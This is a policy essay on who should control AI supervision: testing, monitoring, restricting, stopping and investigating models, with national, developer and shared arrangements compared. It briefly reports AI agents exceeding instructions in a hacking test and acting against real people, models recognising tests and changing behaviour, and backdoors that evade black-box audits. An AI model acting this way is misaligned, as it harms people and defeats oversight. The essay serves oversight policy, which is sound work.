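# Who should control AI supervision: national, organisational and foreign control of AI safety tools

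## What AI supervision involves and who can carry it out

AI supervision means testing an AI system, watching it in use, restricting what it does, stopping it, and investigating what went wrong. It depends on safety tools: software and data, rights of access to the system, and people who know how to use them. Most of these tools belong to a few developers, the companies that train AI models and usually run them for customers. The most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, come mainly from the United States. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a February report for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, cites estimates that US firms developed over 70% of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. It adds that independent access to the means of safety testing is limited. Governments,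 hospitals and companies elsewhere therefore rely on systems that a foreign company can examine much more closely than they can, and they disagree about whether to accept this.

A hypothetical health ministry, in a country with no frontier developer, receives thousands of patient letters a week and uses a foreign developer's model to sort them into urgent, routine and administrative. The model runs in the developer's data centres. The ministry sends each letter over the internet and gets a label back. Here the ministry is the deploying organisation, and the home government is the government of the country where the developer is based.

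### The five tasks

Testing means finding out how a system behaves, preferably before anyone relies on it. The ministry could take 2,000 letters that nurses have already sorted, run them through the model, and count how many urgent ones it marks as routine. The ministry would need an account with the developer, the letters, a little computing power and someone who can draw a fair sample.

Tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, take far more effort. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. Tailored attempts to draw out everything a model can do, with some probing by experts, take another one to two weeks.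 Full red-teaming, in which specialists try hard to get harmful help from the model, can take several weeks, as can studies that compare people using the model with people using a search engine. Even with all this testing, AISI thought the science was too new to certify any system as safe.

AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, so the software is easy to obtain. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what else an evaluation needs: computing power, access to the model, test data, and the funding and agreements that keep all of this available over time.

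Watching starts once the system is in use. At the ministry, a clerk might re-read fifty sorted letters a day while a chart tracks the share that the model marks urgent. If that share drops from 8% to 3% in the week after the developer updates the model, somebody should notice. Watching requires logs, staff to read them, and someone with the authority to act on what the staff find. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says of monitoring in general that overseers need to know what a system is doing and be able to intervene.

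Supervisors differ in what they can observe. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a study from May 2026 that drew on 25 expert interviews, lists four places to look: the model's internal computations, the reasoning text it produces before answering, its actions in the outside world, and its messages to other AI systems. A customer of a hosted service sees the model's answers and actions. The developer can see the rest and chooses how much of it to share.

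Restricting means setting limits in advance on what the model can do. The ministry may let the model attach a label to a letter but block it from replying to patients or opening medical records. Most of this happens in the ministry's own software and mainly requires competent engineers, but only the developer can change the filters inside its service.

The ministry can stop using the model by disconnecting the service and handing the letters back to clerks, if it still employs enough of them. Only the developer, or a government with legal power over the developer, can stop the model for other users. The developer can also stop the service when the ministry wants to keep it.

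Investigation begins after something has gone wrong. Suppose a letter about chest pain went into the routine pile and the patient came to harm. Investigators need the letter, the logged label, the version of the model that produced that label, and a way to run that version again. Developers often replace their models, so that version may be gone within months. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes lasting access to superseded models among the things outsiders need to repeat a test. Investigators may also need legal authority to make a developer hand over its records.

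All five tasks came up in a single episode at AISI in 2026. In August the institute reported that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions during a test of hacking skills and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute responded by pausing its riskiest cyber tests, tightening internet access, monitoring tests in real time and reconsidering their design. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing. AISI could make these changes itself because it ran the test environment. The health ministry is in a weaker position because the developer holds some of the logs and filters the ministry would want to access.

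AISI is a national AI safety institute, meaning a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of the UK's science and technology ministry and calls itself the first state-backed organisation of its kind. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems over roughly two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The American counterpart, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Singapore, Kenya and Australia also have institutes, and the European Union's AI Office takes part in the joint tests of a ten-member international network. Such an institute could help the health ministry with tests it lacks the staff to run, and it need not have the power to order a model off the market.

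### Black-box and white-box access

How much an outsider can learn from a test depends on how much access to the model the developer gives them. With black-box access, a tester can only write inputs and read the outputs. White-box access covers the whole system, so the tester can also read the weights (the numbers set in training that make up the model), follow the activations (the numbers the model computes as it handles a particular input), and train the model further (fine-tuning). Grey-box access lies between the two and might include the probability that the model gives to each possible next word.

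These definitions follow *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to material about the model, such as source code, training data and the developer's own test results. The health ministry, as an ordinary customer, has black-box access.

Casper and colleagues gave several reasons why black-box access is not enough for a demanding audit. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour. The ministry's 2,000 letters may not contain the phrase that triggers it. Black-box testers also cannot examine the system's parts separately. If a hosted service gives a safe answer, the model may be safe or a filter may have caught an unsafe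 answer, and testers cannot tell which from outside. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions and leave the underlying flaw in place. Testers also cannot rely on the model's explanations, since a patient who asks why it put a letter in the wrong pile may get an account that has little to do with the real cause.

White-box access helps with each of these problems. Black-box testers have to find inputs that make a model fail by trial and error, but testers with white-box access can use the model's internal calculations to guide the search. They can also study the mechanisms behind a bad answer, and fine-tune the model to see whether it has harmful abilities that its normal training hides.

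*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model, but also as the minimum that every auditor should have. Black-box results show how the system behaves in practice, and the method works regardless of the system's internal design. The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because the access an auditor needs depends on the purpose of the audit. Black-box access and a good sample are enough for the ministry to find out how many urgent letters the model misses, but outputs alone cannot establish whether somebody has planted a trigger that misroutes letters from one region.

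AISI reported in May 2026 that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. This strengthens the case for deeper access, because an auditor who sees only a model's answers has less reason to expect the same answers in daily use.

Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that access had improved for some evaluators, who had begun to receive reasoning text and more time, while many others still had black-box access and only days to work. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Under AISI's 2024 tiers, that is enough time for automated tests but not for full red-teaming.

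The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access and does not spell out what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to fill the gap:

- black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update;
- grey-box access with substantial information, for a release that brings a significant jump in ability;
- white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a step-change in ability or a release decision that hangs on the result.

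*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to AI systems as currently dependent on developers' discretion and often limited to black-box queries.

Developers have real reasons to limit outside access. Outsiders who can read a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and design. Someone who learns how the safety filters work can help others get past them, and stolen weights cannot be recalled. Casper and colleagues propose what they call "de facto white-box" access, under which auditors run whatever analysis they like through an interface but cannot copy the weights. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably contain the risks, though they concede that some of the privacy-preserving technology is still too slow and cumbersome for wide use. The security objection is strong against giving the weights to every health ministry that asks, but much weaker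 against supervised access for a few vetted testers.

Deep access can also come with conditions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and the raw reasoning text, but the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. Adan and colleagues' definition of independence requires more than access. Evaluators must be able to choose their methods and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. They must also have the means to run and repeat the tests, and institutions that last.

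### Sovereign control as a matter of degree

Tanner and colleagues define AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make its own decisions about critical AI, whereas politicians often speak of it as something a country either has or lacks. They conclude that almost no country can control everything AI requires, from minerals and chips to models and staff. Sovereignty therefore means a country's "capacity to set the terms of its dependencies". Chatham House, the London policy institute, takes a similar view of middle powers, countries with economic or regulatory weight but no frontier developer. It considers complete independence unachievable for most countries but some control possible.

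Sovereign control over supervision is the ability to carry out a supervisory task without the continuing consent of a foreign company or government. The health ministry can test its hosted model only while its contract lasts and the developer keeps its account open. It has partial control over investigation, because it could still investigate earlier mistakes from its saved logs if the developer closed the account.

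Adan and colleagues apply a similar standard in their study of who controls AI evaluation. They count an evaluator as controlling its resources only if no provider can withdraw them at will during the funded period. A research grant meets this standard, while free credits from an AI company count as partial control. Adan and colleagues also examined a 2025 joint test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, but the published record does not show Kenya running any models. The exercise shows that a country can do a substantial share of the work on a test while others hold the equipment, although, as they acknowledge, the record does not prove that Kenya could not have run a model.

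Three things are easily mistaken for sovereign control, and the most common is probably storing data within the country. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025), written by two Accenture researchers in a personal capacity, points out that a law may keep data inside a country and still let foreign entities access and manage it. Such a law also doesn't remove dependence on foreign cloud services or on models trained by others. The ministry could keep every patient letter on a server in the capital and be no better able to find out why the model misread one.

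Owning a model, or the machines it runs on, is different from controlling it. Under a 2024 deal in the United Arab Emirates, the country still owns the physical infrastructure through its state-aligned company G42, while Microsoft has operational control and responsibility for compliance. Tanner and colleagues judge that this cedes many decisions on governance and security to a US company. Singh and Sengupta warn that updates and links to outside services can also gradually bring foreign dependencies into a model that began as a national one, unless an institution can audit it as it changes.

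Their paper also shows how supervision can drop out of the picture altogether. It scores a country between 0 and 1 on each of four pillars, data (D), computing infrastructure (C), control over models (M) and fit with local norms (N), and combines the scores into a sovereignty index:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

The weights w add up to one and reflect a government's priorities. Control over models rises with direct spending and with the product of D and C, so a country with abundant data but no computers gains nothing from its data on that pillar. The formula captures the idea of degree well, but it has no separate term for the ability to test or stop a system. A country could therefore score high without employing anyone who can examine the systems it owns.

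The third is the right to make rules. The EU's AI Act makes access to the European market conditional on safety requirements, which gives the EU influence over companies outside its borders. Yet Europe imports over 80% of its technology, according to a figure that Tanner and colleagues cite. A rule can oblige a developer to submit to a test, but somebody must have the staff, computing power and access to carry it out. If only the developer has them, the regulator will have to rely on the developer's own report.

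### The health ministry under three arrangements

Instead of using the hosted service, the ministry could download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can obtain and run, and install it on its own machines. It could also use a model built in its own country by a company or public body. The table shows who could do what in each case.

**Illustration: who could supervise the letter-sorting system**

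| Task | Foreign hosted service | Open-weight model on the ministry's own machines | Nationally built model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The ministry, with black-box access; the developer, in full | The ministry or a national institute, with white-box access | The national developer, in full; the ministry or an institute, as far as law or contract allows |
| Watch | The ministry sees letters and labels; the developer can see the model's internal workings | The ministry, including internal workings | Whoever runs the model, either the ministry or the national developer |
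| Restrict | The ministry limits what the model can reach; the developer controls the built-in filters | The ministry | The ministry and the national developer |
| Stop | The ministry, for its own use; the developer, for every customer | The ministry, for its own copy; nobody, for all copies elsewhere | The ministry, for its own use; the national developer or the state, for every user of a hosted version |
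| Investigate | The ministry, from its own logs; the developer, for the rest | The ministry, from its logs and the saved model; the original developer holds the training records | The ministry or an institute, with the national developer's records if it can obtain them |

The table shows who could do each task, but doing it well also takes skilled staff. A ministry that has an open-weight model but no machine-learning engineers can't make real use of its white-box access. Skilled evaluators can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, as METR's record shows. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its tests of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models, as having no company involvement, and its tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships.

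With a nationally built model, the ministry needs the consent of a domestic company instead of a foreign one. That consent may be easier to obtain because the company answers to the same government as the ministry. All three arrangements are likely to run on foreign chips.

There are four positions on who should control AI supervision tools. Supporters of national control want each country to be able to test, monitor, restrict, stop and investigate the AI it depends on without asking a foreign company or government. Others would rely on the developers and their home governments, because they know the models best and have full access to them. A third group would give the final say to the organisation that uses the AI, in this case the health ministry, because it knows the work and is accountable for any harm. Supporters of shared supervision want countries to pool their institutes, tests and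 findings, because few can afford to supervise AI alone.

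## The case for national control

The case for national control starts from a government's duty to its own public. Most people who make it are talking about AI in general (models, data centres, chips), so applying it to supervision takes some extra steps. Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. A state answers for harm on its territory.
2. Supervising AI requires access to the systems and tools to examine them.
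3. A foreign company or government can withdraw the access it controls, or use it to serve its own interests.
4. A state must therefore hold enough of the means of supervision itself.

Supporters disagree about how much national control is enough. On the strong version, a country needs its own models, computing power and safety tools. On the weak version, it can use models built by foreign companies, but needs its own testers and tools to check them and the power to stop a service.

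### Responsibility for harm

If the health ministry's model puts a letter about chest pain in the routine pile, the patient's family will complain to the ministry, and parliament will question the minister. Neither the family nor parliament has much power over a developer abroad. The AI Security Institute describes its purpose in similar terms. It says governments need to understand AI and act on its risks to keep the public safe. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, linked public safety to sovereignty in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), saying that Britain must be able to protect its people and "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

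One objection to national control is that a state can be responsible for a result without doing every check itself. Medicines regulators, for example, often rely on assessments by regulators in other countries. A small country might protect its public better by accepting the findings of a competent foreign institute than by founding a weak one.

Whether a model can help someone build a weapon has much the same answer everywhere, so one good test can serve many countries. Shared tests work less well for particular uses. Turobov (2025), in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?*, an article for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, notes that AISI tests frontier models, while auditors can reach hundreds of systems in hospitals, welfare offices and councils only if the vendor agrees. A foreign institute is unlikely to study how a model sorts patients' letters in one country's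 health service, so a state that is responsible for such a system has to arrange the check at home.

### Access and tools

Turobov argues that a government cannot judge a system's bias, accuracy or legality without the model's weights, its training data and the logic behind its decisions. A government that can use AI only on one vendor's terms has "rented access", and the vendor can change those terms. Turobov considers the "locus of control", meaning who can set and enforce the rules, much more important than where the technology comes from.

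techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article about military systems, is one of the few pieces that apply the sovereignty argument directly to testing. It treats the ability to evaluate a system under real operating conditions as the decisive test of control. "If you cannot characterise these failures yourself, you rely on the vendor."

The article's main example is a dispute in February 2026 between Anthropic and the US military, which faced losing an AI system that it used throughout its operations. The company considered current systems too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the government disagreed. According to the article, the military had no independent way to evaluate the system's behaviour, and the two sides had no shared basis for settling the question. The example supports the need for testers but weakens the case for building models at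 home, because the US government lacked the means to check the model even though its developer was American.

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the state must own anything. Black-box access is enough for simple checks, and a contract or law could oblige the developer to open the system to auditors for harder questions. Some of the work needs no help from the developer. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey study, point out that any organisation can contain an AI system on its own infrastructure by limiting the system's passwords and permissions, separating networks and keeping logs good enough to reveal a runaway process.

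Supporters of national control reply that a contractual right depends on the other side being both willing and free to honour it. A developer may want to keep its promise, but its own government may forbid it from doing so.

### Foreign control as a risk

George Williamson, the new head of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI and data science, expressed this worry in October 2026: "We shouldn't depend solely on systems we can't inspect or control". *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was referring to defence, national security, critical infrastructure and healthcare, and that he spoke a few months after Washington had temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's top models. The words "inspect or control" also apply to supervision, though most of the interview was about continued use of AI systems.

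Other European leaders share the British worry. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, responded to the same episode by warning that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, has warned that Europe risks losing access to both American and Chinese AI. Both were speaking about the use of AI, so their warnings support national supervision only by extension.

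A foreign government can also keep access open but attach conditions to it. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the United States to ask for concessions, such as limits on technological cooperation with China, and note that the United Arab Emirates has already accepted terms of this kind. They compare AI with satellite navigation. Because the United States could deny the GPS signal in a crisis, Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally for decades, spent tens of billions of dollars between them on their own systems.

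The comparison with satellite navigation is good evidence that governments distrust assurances even from allies, but weaker evidence that copying the technology is wise. A navigation satellite stays useful for years, while a frontier model loses its lead within months.

Woodward and Rogoyski also consider the objection that the June restrictions were an aberration. The United States partly restored access within weeks, and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have good reason to keep foreign customers. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a measure once they have shown that it works, and that in June the government's order overrode the developer's commercial interest. They concede that they are generalising from a single case.

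Applying this premise to supervision raises a difficulty that its supporters seldom discuss. If a foreign government cuts off the health ministry's model, the ministry loses a useful service, but it also no longer has that model to supervise. A cut-off harms supervision in two narrower situations:

- the model stays in use while the testers lose their access to it;
- other people can use the model against the country, for instance in cyberattacks, and the country's own experts cannot study it.

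Both are realistic. *Locked in*, from the British think tank IPPR, says that the United States asked developers to hold back new models from AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale. But they add that it relies on goodwill because it has no legal power to make companies share their models. This reliance is stronger evidence for national control of supervision than the June cut-off, because if companies stopped sharing, British hospitals and offices would still be using foreign models that the institute could no longer test.

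### The strong and weak versions

UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 British AI businesses, comes closest to the strong version of this case. In October 2026 it warned the Chancellor that Britain could become a "vassal state" (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*). It complained that the economy depends on foreign companies for models, computing infrastructure and services, and that separate funding announcements did not amount to a strategy. UKAI cited a recent Google Cloud outage that disrupted banks, businesses and courts. The outage shows the danger of relying on a few providers, but a British provider can break down too. UKAI's members would also receive much of the money it wants the government to spend.

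The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the British government, has also urged it to draw up an AI sovereignty plan, warning that the country could otherwise end up as a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). Technology executives asked for £20 billion for sovereign AI in an open letter (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). An attempt by the British company Cosine is already under way. With partners including BT, HSBC and BAE, it plans to train a national model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*).

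These arguments are mainly about prosperity and security of supply. They support national control of supervision only if a country supervises AI better when it also builds AI. There are two plausible reasons to think it does. First, a government can require a domestic developer to give national examiners full access to its model, without needing a foreign government's cooperation. Second, supervisors may need capable AI of their own to keep up with the systems they supervise. In July 2026 a group of companies including Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta applied the second reason to cyber security, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers.

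Neither reason gives the strong version much support. Hospitals and firms will keep using foreign models wherever they are better or cheaper, and criminals will use whatever they can get. A country with its own model would still have to test all the others, so it would need everything in the weak version as well. In their July statement, the companies also defended open-weight models, which a country can run without having trained them. Britain obtained some of the developers' know-how by hiring people who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and are now among AISI's leaders.

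Ownership may also be less complete than it looks. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, in which about 70% of national AI projects had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. According to the index, countries that build data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies mostly come to depend on another layer of American technology.

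The techUK article is the clearest defence of the weak version. It argues that the government should treat the capacity to test AI as critical national infrastructure, fund it accordingly, and build testing into procurement from the start. It also argues that Britain's existing testers are too scattered and too poorly funded for a defence ministry with more than 400 AI initiatives.

Woodward and Rogoyski also reject the race to the frontier and argue that dependent states most need the capacity to "evaluate, contain and operate" whatever models they can obtain. By including "operate", they go a step beyond the weak version. They want each country to store the weights of suitable open models and have enough domestic computing power to run them if a foreign service disappears.

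Williamson and Turobov also fall between the two versions. Williamson wants Britain to have some AI it can use without anyone's permission, and proposes smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups "without trying to copy what frontier labs are doing". Turobov emphasises control rather than origin, which sounds like the weak version, but the article also asks for national control of data and infrastructure, and for a law reserving a growing share of public AI contracts outside defence for British firms. Such a quota would help British industry but has less to do with auditing, since a hospital can buy from a British firm and still fail to check the product.

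Open-weight models make the middle ground more attractive than it was a year ago. AISI found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Running such models still takes a lot of hardware. The developer of Kimi K3, another large Chinese model, recommends at least 64 specialised chips working together.

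Both versions give a government more power over AI, which it could misuse against critics or competitors. The weak version, for example, lets it shut down a service.

### The objection of cost

Critics of national control often say that countries cannot afford it. Whether that is true depends on the version of national control they mean. The table compares AISI's own funding figure with estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski compiled and describe as orders of magnitude. The conversion from pounds to dollars uses the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, about $1.34 to the pound.

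**The cost of supervising, running and building AI models**

| Activity | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| AISI's funding | £66 million ($89 million) a year |
| Independent testing and the skilled staff for it | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Domestic computing to run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or field | Under $10 million per model |
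| Training one frontier model, 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Training one frontier model, late 2027 (projected) | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| A cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3 billion to $5 billion |

A $1 billion training run would use up about eleven years of AISI's funding, and a $3 billion run about 34 years. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations teams. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model. For a $500 million model, that is $125 million to $250 million, so the researchers for one model can cost more than all of AISI does in a year.

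In October 2026 the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI but did not say over what period it would be spent. Even if AISI spent it all in one year on top of its existing funding, the total would be about $250 million, a quarter of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

The comparison omits costs on both sides. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which it lists separately from its £66 million, and it works on unreleased models that developers paid to build. A country without a public supercomputer or good relations with the developers would get less for the same sum. The training figures exclude most of the cost of data centres and power supply. Training costs also recur, and the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to the research group Epoch AI, whose modelling Woodward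 and Rogoyski use.

The strong version looks difficult even for a rich country. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts of power, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) stresses that leading systems need enormous amounts of capital, talent and energy, and it concludes, as Woodward and Rogoyski report, that most countries neither can nor need to match them. The £20 billion in the executives' letter would pay for several training runs at the prices projected for 2027, so money alone does not rule the strong version out for Britain. But the same sum would fund AISI at its current level for about 300 years, so spending it on models would be a very poor-value way of supervising AI, though a government might have industrial or military reasons to do so.

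Supporters of national models have a fair answer to part of this. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves roughly every eight months, so a determined country can build something like last year's frontier model for much less than the original cost. Such a model could sort the health ministry's letters well, but it would be less useful for finding out what this year's foreign models can do.

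A country of Britain's size, at least, can afford the weak version. AISI already exists, and its $89 million a year is consistent with Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for independent testing. Britain mainly lacks the legal authority to audit deployed systems, so AISI still has to ask developers for their models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of that authority would be modest.

A publicly funded national institution can still depend partly on AI companies. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Adan and colleagues would count such credits as only partial control.

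The same problem is harder for smaller countries. A government with a tenth of Britain's budget can't easily spend $89 million a year on testers, and it has less to offer a developer in return for early access. It may have to pool testers with other countries to achieve even the weak version.

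## The case for relying on developers and their home governments

A government that cannot pay for its own testers could leave most supervision of frontier models to the companies that build them and the governments with legal power over those companies. The health ministry would still check how well the model sorted its letters. But it would trust the developer to look for dangerous abilities, correct faults and stop a model that misbehaved, and the home government to step in if the developer did not. Many of the arguments for this arrangement come from critics of national AI projects, though these critics rarely defend all of it.

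### Knowledge of the model

A developer can study a model from the start of training, long before any customer or foreign institute has access to it. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. A foreign government that tested only products on sale could not have found that evidence.

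The developer also has more evidence to examine. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes how OpenAI monitors its models internally. One system reads the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, monitor the model's internal state and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. To copy this system, a foreign institute would need the developer's raw data and a great deal of computing power.

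Developers' advantage is much greater in understanding the model than in understanding the work it does. For example, a nurse who works in a region knows how patients there describe chest pain, but a developer's engineers probably don't.

### Power to correct and stop a model

An update that makes the model miss urgent letters may also affect hospitals in ten other countries, and only the developer can correct or withdraw it for all of them at once. The argument applies only to hosted models, not to open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

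OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has built to track every research job in which a model produces output, including training and evaluation, and to halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself goes down. The 35-second figure applies to OpenAI's research infrastructure, so the health ministry can infer little from it about how quickly the company would withdraw a product. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

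A developer can also withhold a model from customers. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Giving up a planned release is costly, so the decision is evidence that internal tests can override commercial plans. Outsiders still can't tell how many other models the company should have held back.

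If a developer refuses to act, its home government can force it to, as the US government's June restrictions on Anthropic showed. No foreign health ministry has that power, though supporters of national control treat the episode as a warning. The home government may also see models earlier. An American executive order provides for government access up to 30 days before release, according to the policy writer Anton Leicht in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*.

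### The cost of duplicate testing

If twenty countries each built a technical team the size of AISI's, they would need at least 2,000 specialists in total. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that an entire new frontier laboratory would need about 3,000 technical staff. The Lawfare article *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) calls the shortage of talent perhaps the largest obstacle to full national control of AI. Specialists who repeat tests already run in other countries have less time to design better ones.

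Some duplication is worthwhile because a second team may catch the first team's mistakes, but a twentieth team is much harder to justify than a second.

Extra testers also create a security problem. A report on how to get past a model's safety filters can help attackers do so, and testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon may produce dangerous instructions. Every institute that holds such findings needs secure computers and trustworthy staff, and a thief can target the one with the weakest protection. This is a good reason to limit who runs the most dangerous tests, but it does not apply to the ministry's check of 2,000 sorted letters.

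Separate national regimes could also make conflicting demands. OpenAI has promised to advocate compatible international approaches to measuring what models can do and managing their risks. Developers have an interest in facing one set of rules, but common rules would also help a small country that wants to use test results from elsewhere.

The cost of fragmentation depends on what the rules require. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises two views. On the first, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only its documentation, so an additional regime adds little cost. On the second, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a different model for each market would cost too much, so developers that sign the code would follow European rules worldwide.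 Neither view implies that there should be a single supervisor. Countries can agree on a test, run it separately with the same software and compare the results.

### Leicht's argument about middle powers

The most detailed case against trying to govern frontier AI from abroad is *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), by Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It addresses AI safety advocates who want middle powers to influence how American and Chinese companies develop their models. Leicht thinks this strategy was always unlikely to work and now does harm.

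His main example is the EU's AI Act. He considers its provisions on general-purpose models better than the rest of the law, but doubts that Europe will enforce them once they become a burden. A developer that finds a requirement too annoying can ask the US administration for help. He sees even less hope in the United Nations, which has little real influence over an issue when a major power objects. Rules for foreign technology companies used to work best when mid-level officials negotiated them with little public attention. Now that governments everywhere regard AI as strategically important, the US government watches closely for attempts to constrain American companies.

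Leicht adds that when a middle power uses its limited bargaining power on frontier regulation, it has less left for its own economic and security interests. Leicht also argues that these attempts lead American politicians to associate AI safety with foreign interference, which makes safety rules harder to pass in the one country that could enforce them on most frontier developers.

He thinks middle powers should govern how AI is used. In his view, they should build defences against criminals and hostile states that use AI, protect their workers from economic decline, and help keep international relations stable. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) make the related argument that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

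For the health ministry, this would mean supervising the letter-sorting service at home and leaving the underlying model's development to the company and the US government. Leicht's reason is that middle powers lack the strength to do more, and he does not claim that developers supervise themselves well.

The case depends mainly on whether middle powers are as weak as this argument assumes. To test this kind of scepticism, Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU. They found that prohibitions target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what an AI system can do. No jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Most middle powers therefore already concentrate on use, much as Leicht recommends. This pattern doesn't show that stronger rules would fail, since most of these governments have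 not tried them.

A country that can't influence how OpenAI trains a model can still test the finished model and refuse to buy it. Leicht's argument is therefore compatible with the weak version of national control.

His later essays make him an even less likely defender of full reliance. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, from February 2026, argues that middle powers should import frontier AI, but he rejects ordinary subscriptions and developer accounts as a reliable way to do it. He wants governments to negotiate long-term agreements with developers that guarantee access for public services and private firms, often in exchange for hosting data centres. The agreements should protect against three different risks:

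- For price rises, he recommends contracts and software that let a country switch suppliers.
- For shortages, he recommends several suppliers in different places, and perhaps more domestic computing.
- For a complete cut-off, he recommends secure domestic infrastructure for national security work and a less advanced model from a close ally as a fallback.

These agreements mainly cover supply, but a government could use the same negotiations to ask for test access, logs and notice of updates. The health ministry would be unlikely to get such terms on its own.

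In June, after the US government had forced the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5, Leicht went further and wrote in *The Moonshot* that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI". He estimates that real independence would require a coalition of democracies to spend about $500 billion over four years, including $275 billion to $300 billion on chips and data centres, $65 billion on staff, and $80 billion on keeping the support of voters and industries. The £20 billion that British technology executives requested would cover about 5% of the total. Leicht warns that the figures are rough and doubts that governments will pay, so he again favours managing dependence through access deals and closer economic ties.

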